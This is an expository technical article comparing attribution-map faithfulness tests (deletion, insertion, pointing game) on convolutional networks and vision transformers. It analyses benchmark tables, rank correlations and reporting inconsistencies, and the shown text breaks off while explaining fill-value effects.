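# Why attribution faithfulness scores differ between convolutional networks and vision transformers

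## Attribution maps, deletion and insertion tests, and the networks compared

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class it has learned, such as "goldfish" or "sports car". Researchers can then compute an attribution map, which gives each pixel or patch a score meant to show how much it contributed to one of the model's outputs. They often display the map as a coloured heatmap over the picture and use it to find out what a prediction depends on, such as whether a network recognises cows by the animal or by the grass under it.

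No independent record of the true contributions exists, so researchers test the maps indirectly. The most widely used tests remove or restore pixels in the order given by the map and track the class probability. Researchers developed these tests on convolutional networks such as VGG and ResNet and now also run them on vision transformers (ViT), where the same attribution method can get a different score and rank differently against other methods. The cause could lie in the maps, the networks or the tests, and distinguishing between these requires some knowledge of how each works.

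### Faithfulness, localisation and stability

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) formally defines an attribution method as a function γ that takes an image x and a model f and returns γ(x, f), a vector with one number per input dimension, where a higher number means greater importance. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so researchers have to merge three channel scores into one, either with a norm, which discards the sign, or with a sum, which keeps it.

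Faithfulness is how well an attribution map matches the influence of each part of the input on the model's output. It is easy to confuse with localisation, which is how well the map covers the object in the picture. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a car on a road. If the network used the road to classify the image as a car, a faithful map highlights the road, but it will score lower when compared with a box drawn around the car.

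An experiment on handwritten digits shows that this can happen. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) inverted only pixels outside the pen strokes of threes and fours, starting with those their map scored highest. The probability of the correct digit fell fast, and the threes turned into eights. The blank space on the left of a three is part of what makes it a three, but scoring the map against a mask of the pen strokes would have counted those high scores as errors. Digits suit this argument because single strokes distinguish their classes, but Bach and colleagues expect the same of photographs in which the surroundings are informative.

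The usual localisation test is the pointing game, which counts a hit when the highest-scored pixel lies inside the object's box. The score is hits divided by hits plus misses. In photographs, the boxes are large and central. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) found that even a randomly placed point scores 0.61 on 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs.

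Stability, or robustness, is a third property: how little the map changes when the image changes slightly. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, measure it as the largest change in the map over all small disturbances e of size at most r:

$$\text{SENS}(\gamma, f, x) = \max_{\|e\|_2 \le r} \|\gamma(x+e, f) - \gamma(x, f)\|$$

A map that ignored the model and never changed would get a perfect zero on this stability measure. Attention rollout (explained below) came close to this on one vision transformer. It was the most stable of the 13 methods that Nishankar and colleagues tested, but its pointing-game score of 0.64 was barely above that of the random point. Good results on localisation or stability are therefore no evidence of faithfulness.

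### Two convolutional networks and a transformer

VGG (2014) and ResNet (2015) are convolutional networks. Each layer slides small filters, mostly 3 × 3, across its input, so each output value depends only on a small neighbourhood of that input. The same filter weights apply at every position. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(0, z), then sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Pooling layers or larger filter steps shrink the grid from stage to stage. Max pooling, for example, keeps the largest value of each 2 × 2 block. A 224 × 224 pixel image ends up as a 7 × 7 grid with hundreds or thousands of channels, and each channel is a feature map that roughly preserves the image's spatial layout.

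VGG16 feeds that last grid into three fully connected layers. ResNet-50 averages each channel over the whole grid and applies one linear layer to the averages. Unlike VGG, ResNet also has residual connections. Each block adds its result to its input, y = x + F(x), so both the signal and its gradient can bypass the block's layers.

The vision transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, first cuts the image into patches. ViT-B/16 cuts a 224 × 224 image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, while ViT-B/32 uses 49 larger patches. A linear layer turns each patch into a token, a vector that represents the patch (768 numbers in ViT-B), and the model adds a code for the patch's position. The model also has a class token, which belongs to no patch. In the standard model, the final classifier uses only this token.

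Tokens exchange information by self-attention. The network computes from every token a query, a key and a value, and collects them in matrices Q, K and V. With d the length of a key, it then forms

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(QK^\top/\sqrt{d}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV$$

Row i of A holds the weights used to average the values of all tokens for token i. Any patch can therefore affect any other in the first block, whereas a convolutional network needs many layers to connect opposite corners of the image. Each block also contains a small two-layer network that processes each token separately, and residual links around both the attention step and this network.

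Vision transformers use layer normalisation and GELU where convolutional networks such as ResNet use batch normalisation and ReLU, and some attribution methods depend on the convolutional versions. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales each token to mean zero and variance one before a learned scaling, so every entry of the result depends on all the other entries of that token. Batch normalisation is a fixed scaling once training is over. GELU is the function z·Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is smooth and lets small negative values through.

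"ViT" also refers loosely to a family of models. DeiT keeps the original ViT design but changes the training. Swin restricts attention to local windows that shift between layers, and it has no class token.

### How the methods compute a map

The simplest map is the gradient, which gives each pixel the value $|\partial F_c / \partial x|$, where $F_c(x)$ is the model's score for class c. This value is the rate at which the score responds to a tiny change in that pixel. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, object that the gradient measures which changes would make the picture more or less like a car, but doesn't show which parts of the picture are evidence for a car.

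Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight line from a reference image x′, often black, to the actual image:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores then sum to the difference between $F_c(x)$ and $F_c(x')$. In practice, a sum over tens of steps (50 in the benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues) approximates the integral. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image because raw gradients in deep networks are noisy. Ordinary backpropagation through a ReLU blocks the gradient wherever the ReLU's input was negative. Guided Backpropagation also blocks negative gradients.

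Grad-CAM works on feature maps inside the network. The researcher picks a target layer, the layer whose activations the method weights and sums. With $A^k$ the k-th feature map of that layer and Z its number of positions, the map is

$$\text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

enlarged to the size of the picture. On ResNet-50 the usual target layer has only 7 × 7 positions, which is why Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs. A transformer has no feature maps of this kind, and the user has to lay the patch tokens back out on their grid to get a substitute.

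Perturbation methods need no access to the inside of the network. Occlusion slides a grey or black square across the picture and records how far the class probability drops at each position. The size of the square is up to the user: Petsiuk and colleagues used 64 × 64 pixels with a stride of 8, Kowsar and colleagues 10 × 10 with a stride of 10. RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed, darkens the picture with thousands of random masks $M_i$ and scores each pixel λ by the average probability when that pixel was visible:

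$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{p_1 M_1(\lambda) + \dots + p_N M_N(\lambda)}{N\,\bar{m}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the class probability for the picture under mask $M_i$, N the number of masks and $\bar{m}$ the mean value of a mask. The procedure starts each mask as a random 7 × 7 grid of zeros and ones, then enlarges it smoothly and shifts it by a random amount. It needed 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. LIME, which is related to both methods, switches whole segments of the picture on and off and fits a linear model to the results.

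Attention rollout applies only to transformers. It averages each layer's attention matrix over the heads to get $A_l$, averages the result with the identity matrix $I$ to account for the residual connection, and multiplies through the layers: $R_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I)R_{l-1}$, starting from $R_0 = I$. The class token's row in the final matrix is the map. The calculation uses no class score, so for a given image rollout gives the same map for "cat" as for "dog". *SkipPLUS* (2024) also repeats an objection from earlier work to using attention as an explanation, which is that self-attention is only a small part of a transformer block and the attention weights leave out the rest.

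Layer-wise relevance propagation, from Bach and colleagues, starts with the output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, under the rule that the total stays constant. In the basic version, neuron i receives from every neuron j above it a share in proportion to what it contributed on the way forward:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{h} a_{h} w_{hj}}\, R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron i and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron j. Positive relevance is evidence for the class, and negative relevance is evidence against it. Bach and colleagues defined the approach by its conservation rule and did not specify exact formulas, so there are several variants. AttnLRP, a variant for transformers, adds separate rules for the softmax and for the matrix products in self-attention.

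### Deletion and insertion

Bach and colleagues also ran pixel flipping, the forerunner of today's tests. In digit images with pixel values between −1 and 1, they multiplied the highest-scored pixels by −1, 1% of the image at a time, until the predicted digit changed. Pixels in photographs have no natural opposite, so Samek and colleagues replaced squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random values. They replaced the 100 highest-scored squares, 15.7% of the picture, and averaged the drop in the output over all steps.

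For comparison, they also removed squares in random order. For one network trained on scenes, gradient maps did worse than random order on pictures from another collection, SUN397, but at first did clearly better than random order on pictures from the network's own collection. A model's result under random removal or restoration is its random-order score, which shows how much of a curve comes from the loss of pixels, whatever the map.

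Petsiuk and colleagues gave the tests their present form in 2018, without citing either predecessor. Deletion runs as follows:

1. Compute the map and sort the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Record the class probability $h_0$ on the intact picture.
3. Replace the next N pixels with a fill value, run the network again and record the new probability.
4. Repeat until no original pixel is left.
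5. Plot the probabilities against the fraction of pixels removed and take the area under the curve.

With n steps and the trapezoid rule the area is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h_{i-1} + h_i}{2}$$

This is the deletion score, and lower is better because the probability drops sharply early on if the map ranks the influential pixels highest. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the picture, restores the original pixels from the highest-scored down, and computes the same area. A higher insertion score is better. When the output is a probability, both scores lie between 0 and 1.

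A picture with only four patches is enough to see the arithmetic. Say the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9. One map ranks the patches 1, 2, 3, 4, and deleting them in that order brings the probability to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The deletion score is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(0.70 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.3125$$

A second map ranks them in reverse. Now the probabilities are 0.85, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the score is

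$$\tfrac{1}{4}(0.875 + 0.775 + 0.55 + 0.20) = 0.60$$

The first map is better by this test. If both tests use the same fill value, the example also gives the insertion scores. Restoring patches in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 produces the same partial pictures as deleting them in the order 4, 3, 2, 1, but in reverse, so the first map has an insertion score of 0.60 and the second has 0.3125. This relation doesn't hold in the tests Petsiuk and colleagues use, because their fill values differ between deletion and insertion.

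### What the tester has to choose

The fill value is what replaces a removed pixel. Many papers call it the baseline, which is also the term for the reference image in Integrated Gradients. Picard and colleagues sort the options into added noise, a single value such as black or the mean colour, local operations such as shuffling nearby pixels, and filters that keep only part of the image's frequency content. "Set to zero" is ambiguous because zero is black before the usual input normalisation and the mean colour after it.

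Petsiuk and colleagues chose a constant fill for deletion because a good classifier can infer a small blurred region from its surroundings, so blurring it hardly changes the probability. For insertion they chose blur. They argue that an oval region restored on a plain canvas has sharp edges and may look like a balloon. This kind of error is an example of missingness bias, a change in the output caused by the fill value rather than by the loss of information. Half-erased images are also out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the images in the model's training set, and the model's output on them may be erratic. Picard and colleagues found that the ranking of methods under deletion changes with the fill value. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its curves over black, mean colour and blur, which at least keeps a single fill value from deciding the result.

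Testers also choose a step size and a stopping point. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and removing them one at a time would require a run of the network for each, so testers remove a few hundred at a time. Most continue until they have removed every pixel, but *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) lists studies that stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. A deletion curve that stops early includes only the high part of the full curve, so its average height can't be compared with that of a full curve.

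Some tests remove regions larger than a single pixel. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) deletes patches, and *PhaseWin* (2026) divides each picture into 50 superpixels, which are irregular segments of similar colour. When individual pixels are removed, a scattered map leaves tiny holes all over the picture, while a smooth map leaves compact ones. On a ViT, scattered holes may touch nearly every patch and therefore nearly every token.

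Deletion and insertion tests can record either the logit or the probability of a class. The network first computes an unbounded number per class, the logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Petsiuk and colleagues use the probability, Picard and colleagues describe both tests on the logit, and Bach and colleagues had already plotted the two side by side. The two curves can have quite different shapes. With two classes, a logit lead of 5 means a probability of 0.993, a lead of 3 means 0.953 and a lead of 1 means 0.731. Reducing the lead from 5 to 3 therefore lowers the probability by 0.04, while reducing it from 3 to 1 lowers it by 0.22, so a very confident network can lose much of its evidence before its probability falls noticeably. The probability can also fall because another class's logit has risen.

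Papers give less detail on how they handle the sign of the scores. Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values before any test, so pixels that count strongly against the class rank near the top. Kowsar and colleagues only rescale their maps from 0 to 1, which leaves those pixels at the bottom of a signed map's order. One Integrated Gradients map can therefore produce two different deletion orders. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) reports results both for absolute values and for positive evidence only, and the gap between its methods is smaller with absolute values.

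*Making Sense of Dependence* favours deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real image and stays near it for a while, whereas insertion starts from a black image, far from the real one. A blurred starting image should be somewhat closer. The same paper found that sharp, concentrated maps score better on deletion and spread-out maps score better on insertion, so a method can rank ahead of others on one test and behind them on the other, even on the same network.

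### Score levels and rankings

A deletion score of 0.31 on ResNet-50 and one of 0.21 on ViT-B/16 differ in score level, the absolute value of the score on one model. If a less confident network starts at 0.6 instead of 0.9 on the four-patch picture and loses the same proportion at every step, the first map scores 0.208 and the second 0.40. Both scores look better than before, though the maps are unchanged and each patch matters in the same proportion to both networks.

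The method ranking, the order in which a test places several methods on one model, is the same on both networks here. Researchers compare two rankings by Spearman's rank correlation. For m methods without ties, with $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of method i, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation ρ is 1 when two rankings are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. If two neighbours swap places in a ranking of four methods, ρ falls to 0.8. Because a single swap changes ρ this much, a benchmark of four or five methods provides little evidence of whether a ranking carries over from one network to another.

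## What the tests report on ResNet, VGG and ViT

The claim that attribution maps do worse on vision transformers than on convolutional networks can refer to the level of the scores, the ranking of the methods, or the spread between the best and worst methods on one network.

The mean, spread and ranking of the scores can each change without the others. Suppose methods A, B and C have deletion scores of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.08 on a convolutional network. If their scores on a transformer are 0.15, 0.16 and 0.18, only the mean has changed. If they are 0.04, 0.06 and 0.09, the spread is wider but the mean and ranking are the same. If they are 0.08, 0.05 and 0.06, only the ranking has changed.

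Someone choosing an attribution method for a ViT needs the ranking of the methods' scores. The spread of the scores shows how well the test separates methods on that network. The overall level of the scores is the least informative about the maps, because it depends on the network's initial confidence and on how fast that confidence falls when any pixels are removed.

### ResNet-50 and ViT-Base on the same images

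Kowsar and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They drew 5,000 pictures at random from the ImageNet validation set and ran 11 attribution methods on three networks with publicly available weights: ResNet-50, ViT-Base and CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. They scored each network only on the pictures it classified correctly, so the sets of pictures differ slightly.

Five of the methods are variants of Integrated Gradients (IG). Guided IG picks its path from the reference image according to the size of the gradients. Blur IG moves from a blurred picture to the sharp one. IG-IDGI discards the part of each step's gradient that it treats as noise. IG + SmoothGrad averages the result over noisy copies. Random Direction IG integrates along randomly chosen directions, and the study includes it as a lower bound for the rest. The mean scores on ImageNet, from the Kowsar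 and colleagues supplement, are:

| Method | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ViT-Base | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.187 | 0.257 | 0.086 | 0.163 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.320 | 0.404 | 0.055 | 0.143 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.525 | 0.165 | 0.138 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.368 | 0.257 | 0.056 | 0.163 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.406 | 0.083 | 0.142 |
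| IG + SmoothGrad | 0.501 | 0.493 | 0.058 | 0.150 |
| IG-IDGI | 0.377 | 0.406 | 0.063 | 0.111 |
| Blur IG | 0.259 | 0.349 | 0.049 | 0.100 |
| Guided IG | 0.279 | 0.390 | 0.038 | 0.068 |
| Random Direction IG | 0.149 | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.169 |
| Occlusion | 0.248 | 0.354 | 0.073 | 0.192 |

The deletion score, where lower is better, is lower on ResNet-50 than on ViT-Base for every method except Grad-CAM, or 10 of the 11. The average over all methods is 0.073 on ResNet-50 and 0.140 on ViT-Base. Taken alone, these scores suggest that almost every method explains the convolutional network better.

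On insertion, by contrast, seven of the 11 methods score higher, and so better, on ViT-Base, six of them by at least 0.07. The averages are close (0.353 and 0.371). A possible explanation is that ViT-Base keeps a higher probability on incomplete pictures, which raises the area under both curves and so improves the insertion score but worsens the deletion score. This seems simpler than supposing that the maps get better at finding the pixels that restore a prediction and worse at finding the pixels that destroy it.

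Random Direction IG gives some support to this reading. It is the nearest substitute for random-order scores, which the study does not report, though it still uses the network's real gradients and may carry some information. Its area under the curve is larger on ViT-Base in both tests, at 0.240 against 0.149 for insertion and 0.169 against 0.082 for deletion. To account for this difference, each other method's deletion score can be divided by the Random Direction IG score on the same network. For Guided IG, this ratio is 0.46 on ResNet-50 and 0.40 on ViT-Base. By this measure, six of the ten remaining methods do better on ViT-Base and four do better on ResNet-50, whereas nine of the ten had better raw deletion scores on ResNet-50.

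Insertion scores vary more across methods on ResNet-50 (0.149 to 0.630) than on ViT-Base (0.240 to 0.525). Deletion scores span nearly equal ranges, 0.127 on ResNet-50 and 0.124 on ViT-Base, but Grad-CAM accounts for most of the ResNet-50 range. Without it, the scores of the other ten methods span 0.048 on ResNet-50 and still span 0.124 on ViT-Base.

These gaps are narrow enough that the precision of the means matters. The study gives a margin of 0.08 to 0.14 around each deletion score on ViT-Base. If these margins are standard deviations over several thousand images, the standard error of each mean is about 0.002. That would separate Guided IG from every other method, but Integrated Gradients (0.143) and SmoothGrad (0.142) are effectively tied, as are Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation on ResNet-50.

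Kowsar and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the architecture, but they print no rank correlations between the networks. Calculated from the table above, with tied methods sharing a rank, the correlation between ResNet-50 and ViT-Base is 0.86 for insertion and 0.41 for deletion. With 11 methods, a correlation must reach about 0.62 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The insertion ranking therefore carries over well. There is too little evidence to tell how much of the deletion ranking carries over, although Guided IG and Blur IG take the first two places on both networks.

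Most of the change in the insertion ranking comes from Guided Backpropagation, which drops from fifth place to joint ninth. On ViT-Base, its insertion and deletion scores match those of the plain gradient to the third decimal because the network has no ReLU layers for the method to modify. Leaving out Guided Backpropagation raises the correlation to 0.97.

Grad-CAM changes rank the most on deletion, from last on ResNet-50 to fourth on ViT-Base, although it ranks first on insertion on both networks. Its rise of seven places on deletion is partly due to close scores, since the methods ranked fourth to seventh on ViT-Base score between 0.138 and 0.150. The deletion correlation is 0.59 without Grad-CAM and 0.65 when Guided Backpropagation is also excluded.

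In the same table, the insertion and deletion rankings of the 11 methods have a correlation of −0.15 on ResNet-50 and 0.46 on ViT-Base. Switching tests on ResNet-50 thus reorders the methods more than switching from ResNet-50 to ViT-Base under either test.

### Inconsistencies in the benchmark

The transformer's patch size affects these scores, but the study reports it inconsistently. The main text describes the model as ViT-Base/32, while the supplement names a checkpoint with 16-pixel patches. Neither document gives the fill value used for insertion and deletion, although that choice can reverse a ranking. Without it, readers can't tell how much of the difference in ViT-Base's higher curves comes from the network itself and how much from the way it handles one particular fill. The study also omits the average probability on the intact pictures, so readers can't correct the levels for a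 difference in confidence.

The remaining problems concern the average ranks on which the paper bases its recommendations. The study ranks each method on six measures and averages the ranks. Two of the measures are insertion and deletion. PIC and AIC restore regions to a blurred picture and record the confidence and correctness of the prediction, respectively. Infidelity compares the map with the effect of random noise, and sensitivity is the stability measure from the previous section.

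- Grad-CAM's average rank for ResNet-50 on ImageNet is 2.67 in the main table and 4.50 in the supplement. Ranking the supplement's six columns reproduces 4.50, so the supplement agrees with itself. In the main table Grad-CAM is the best method on this network; in the supplement Guided Backpropagation is, with 3.83.
- PIC and AIC are identical to the last printed digit for every method on all three networks, margins included. One measures a ratio of confidences and the other a rate of correct answers, so this is almost certainly an error. It also means that one column counts twice, which favours Grad-CAM because it leads that column on ResNet-50 and ViT-Base.
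- IG + SmoothGrad uses 50 steps and 25 noisy copies according to the main text, but 25 steps and 5 copies according to the supplement.
- The overall ranks on ViT-Base run up to 12, though the study has 11 methods.

The average ranks deserve much less trust than the insertion and deletion columns, which may still be right. The values in those columns are at least plausible, and Guided Backpropagation exactly matches the plain gradient on ViT-Base, as the mathematics predicts.

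### SmoothGrad's fall from first to last

The paper's most striking claim depends on those averages. It says that SmoothGrad ranks first on ResNet-50 and last on ViT-Base, and it warns users that averaging over noise destabilises the gradients of attention layers. The ranks combine ImageNet with ten medical datasets from the MedMNIST collection, grouped into five domains. These are the main table's figures for SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, where lower is better:

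| Domain | SmoothGrad, ResNet-50 | SmoothGrad, ViT | Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4.50 | 4.50 | 2.67 | 2.17 |
| CT scans | 5.78 | 7.33 | 7.78 | 4.00 |
| Ophthalmology | 2.33 | 7.58 | 4.42 | 2.67 |
| Microscopy | 4.17 | 6.61 | 4.72 | 3.06 |
| Dermatology | 4.67 | 7.33 | 5.50 | 4.33 |
| Ultrasound | 6.67 | 7.50 | 4.83 | 5.33 |

SmoothGrad's fall in rank comes entirely from the medical images. On ImageNet, its average rank is the same on both networks. The ImageNet scores also don't support the warning about noise. On ViT-Base, averaging over noise with SmoothGrad improves on the plain gradient, raising the insertion score from 0.257 to 0.406 and lowering the deletion score from 0.163 to 0.142, though the insertion gain is smaller than on ResNet-50. Calling SmoothGrad "last" is too strong, since even the main table ranks Random Direction IG below it.

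The medical comparison also uses different networks. For the MedMNIST datasets, Kowsar and colleagues list their transformer as MedViT-Base, fine-tuned on each dataset. The published MedViT is a hybrid that combines convolution blocks with self-attention. If the benchmark used that design, its medical columns don't compare a convolutional network with a pure transformer, so they can't show how attention affects SmoothGrad.

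SmoothGrad's first place on ResNet-50 is just as doubtful. The ranks in the supplement, averaged over all 11 datasets, are 5.73 for SmoothGrad, 5.71 for IG + SmoothGrad and 5.70 for Occlusion. All 11 methods average between 5.70 and 6.64, and a method ranked at random on every dataset would average 6. Hardly any method stands out on ResNet-50 once the medical images are included.

Some of these datasets are also poorly suited to the tests. On RetinaMNIST and TissueMNIST, the ResNet-50 put effectively every test image in the same class, according to the supplement, and PIC and AIC were exactly 0.500 for all methods. On the breast ultrasound set, which has 156 test images, six of the 11 methods have a higher deletion score than insertion score on ResNet-50. The plain gradient, for example, gets 0.915 for deletion and 0.855 for insertion. If a network's probability averages above 0.9 while the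 tester removes its supposedly most important pixels, the network is hardly reacting to the removal, and the ranking of methods on it means little.

Grad-CAM's pattern is more regular. In the main table, it ranks higher on the transformer than on ResNet-50 in five of the six domains, including ImageNet. But this comparison again mixes ViT-Base with MedViT and counts PIC twice.

### VGG and the differences among convolutional networks

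Comparing one convolutional network with one transformer can't show whether the architecture family caused a change in ranking, because two convolutional networks might differ just as much. To find out, researchers have to run the same tests on several networks. *M4* (2023) sets out to do this with one set of faithfulness metrics for ResNets, MobileNets and transformers. The benchmark's poster, *A Unified XAI Benchmark for Faithfulness Evaluation of Feature Attribution Methods*, also lists VGG among the image models and 5,000 ImageNet validation images as the test set.

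*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, by Duan, Li and colleagues, provides the most useful evidence on rankings within the convolutional family. They tested eight methods on six convolutional networks, including VGG-19, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and four datasets. They left out vision transformers because most of the methods were designed for convolutional networks.

Duan and colleagues' first protocol removes pixels from the highest-scored to the lowest, as deletion does. Their second removes the lowest-scored pixels first, so the network stays accurate for longer if the map is good. With the same fill value, this is insertion in reverse. Unlike the usual tests, both protocols record accuracy over the dataset instead of the class probability. Accuracy falls later, because a network whose probability for the right class drops from 0.9 to 0.5 may still classify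 the picture correctly.

The study then computed rank correlations between three convolutional networks, ResNet-18, Inception-v4 and VGG-19. Three pairs of networks, three datasets and two protocols gave 18 comparisons. Only two exceeded 0.8, the study's threshold for a strong correlation, and both were between ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 on Food-101, a dataset of food photographs. None of the 12 comparisons involving VGG-19 reached 0.8.

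The threshold is hard to meet with eight methods, because the coefficient falls to 0.76 if one method climbs four places and pushes four others down by one. Still, some of the individual changes are large. Layer-wise relevance propagation was the worst method on Inception-v4 with ImageNet under the first protocol, but did much better on ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Integrated Gradients and Guided Grad-CAM (which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map) performed about equally on ResNet-18 trained on Food-101, but very differently on VGG-19 trained on the same images.

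The correlation of 0.86 between ResNet-50 and ViT-Base for insertion is higher than 16 of the 18 values among convolutional networks. The two studies use different methods and measures, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But scores also differ between purely convolutional networks, so a correlation of 0.41 for deletion is no reason to think the disagreement is peculiar to transformers.

The disagreement could also come from random error in the measurements. Duan and colleagues partly checked this by saving ResNet-18 at four points during its training on satellite images and ranking the methods at each. The ranking hardly changed from epoch 100 to epoch 200, and even at epoch 50 it differed only slightly. A test dominated by noise would not produce such consistent rankings. But the check doesn't show whether two networks of the same design, trained separately from different random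 starting weights, would agree as closely, so part of the apparent effect of architecture could come from the individual training run.

The dataset mattered about as much as the network. Of 18 comparisons between datasets with the network held fixed, five gave correlations above 0.8. On VGG-19, Guided Backpropagation did very well with ImageNet but came third from last with Food-101. The two protocols did not correlate strongly in any of nine comparisons on the same network and dataset, which fits the conflict between insertion and deletion on ResNet-50. Four further cases used ROAD, which fills removed pixels with noisy estimates from their neighbours, and also showed no strong correlation.

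### Rankings averaged over many metrics

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues report more reassuring results from a larger benchmark. They tested 17 methods with 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness, including insertion and deletion. For images, they used two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-b0, and one transformer, DeiT. The image datasets were ImageNet, retinal scans and satellite images. Three of the methods use attention weights and run only on DeiT, so only 14 can be compared across the two families.

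In the tests, the rankings of attribution methods mostly carried over from one network to another, and the researchers write that they cannot support the hypothesis that attribution methods behave fundamentally differently on transformers. The exceptions were layer-wise relevance propagation and the class-activation methods Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM. For images, the rankings correlated positively between all three networks, and those of the two convolutional networks were more similar to each other than to DeiT's.

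In a rough calculation from the supplementary tables, the combined faithfulness ranking of the 14 shared methods on the two convolutional networks has a correlation of 0.72 with the ranking on DeiT. Excluding the three class-activation methods raises the correlation to 0.85. Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over several reference images, ranks first in both. Grad-CAM++ falls from fourth on the convolutional networks to eleventh on DeiT, and Grad-CAM falls from third to a tie for sixth.

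This stability comes partly from the design. Each rank combines 11 metrics and three datasets, so changes in a single test on a single dataset partly cancel out. The methods also include LIME and its close relative Kernel SHAP, which both rank near the bottom on every network and so raise the correlation. Without these two, it falls from 0.72 to 0.58.

Averaging also hides how little the metrics agree. With the network and dataset fixed, a method's rank varied across the faithfulness metrics with a standard deviation of about 3.4 places on ResNet-50, 3.3 on EfficientNet-b0 and 3.5 on DeiT. Ranks drawn at random have a standard deviation of 4.0 for 14 places and 4.9 for 17. The metrics therefore share some information, but a method's rank under one poorly predicts its rank under another, on both the convolutional networks and the transformer.

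The benchmark uses only 50 pictures for each combination of network, dataset, method and metric. If deletion scores vary between pictures as much as they do in the table for ViT-Base, the error on a mean over 50 pictures is about 0.016, which is larger than the gap between many neighbouring methods in that table. Comparing methods on the same pictures and combining many metrics both reduce this error, but a single rank from this benchmark is not very reliable.

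Klein and colleagues rescale the scores within each combination before comparing methods, so their benchmark provides no evidence about score levels. Rescaling is reasonable because raw levels are as hard to compare across datasets as across networks. In a task with two classes, for instance, a network that can no longer recognise anything may settle at a probability of 0.5 instead of near zero, which enlarges the area for every method.

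### Two transformers with different patch sizes

*Learn to Rank* provides figures for the corresponding check within the transformer family. It reports insertion and deletion scores on ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 for the full ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images. The paper compares its own method with eight existing ones, most of which were developed for vision transformers, but which also include Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients.

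For those eight methods, scored on the class that the network predicts, the rank correlation between the two transformers is 0.88 for insertion and 0.57 for deletion. Between ResNet-50 and ViT-Base, it was 0.86 and 0.41. These numbers may be close partly by luck, because eight methods are few and the two comparisons share hardly any methods. Even so, the deletion ranking changed considerably with patch size. Integrated Gradients, for example, came seventh of eight on ViT-B/16 and third on ViT-B/32.

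Comparing studies on what should be nearly the same network gives larger differences still:

| Method and source | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on ViT-Base, Kowsar and colleagues | 0.525 | 0.138 |
| Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16, *Learn to Rank* | 0.498 | 0.286 |
| Integrated Gradients on ViT-Base, Kowsar and colleagues | 0.404 | 0.143 |
| Integrated Gradients on ViT-B/16, *Learn to Rank* | 0.554 | 0.186 |

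The insertion score for Integrated Gradients is 0.150 higher in one study than in the other. Within the study by Kowsar and colleagues, moving from ResNet-50 to ViT-Base changed that score by only 0.084. Grad-CAM also beats Integrated Gradients on both tests in one study but loses on both in the other, where it scores worst of all the methods on both ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16.

Several differences in procedure could be responsible. *Learn to Rank* averages over three fill values and includes pictures that the network misclassifies, while Kowsar and colleagues name no fill value and exclude those pictures. The studies may also have computed Grad-CAM at different layers of the transformer or treated negative scores differently. The published numbers don't show which of these differences matters most. Given these numbers, it isn't valid to compare a Grad-CAM score for ResNet-50 from one paper with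 a score for ViT from another and attribute the difference to the architecture.

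## How each architecture responds to removed pixels

One explanation for the higher curves on ViT-Base doesn't involve the quality of the attribution maps at all. It runs as follows:

1. A classifier needs a number at every pixel position, so a deletion test can't leave a hole in the picture. It has to write a fill value there.
2. The filled picture is out-of-distribution, because training photographs rarely contain black squares or thousands of grey specks.
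3. Networks differ in how far their output falls on such pictures, even when the same evidence remains.
4. A deletion or insertion score therefore mixes the quality of the map with the network's tolerance of the fill.

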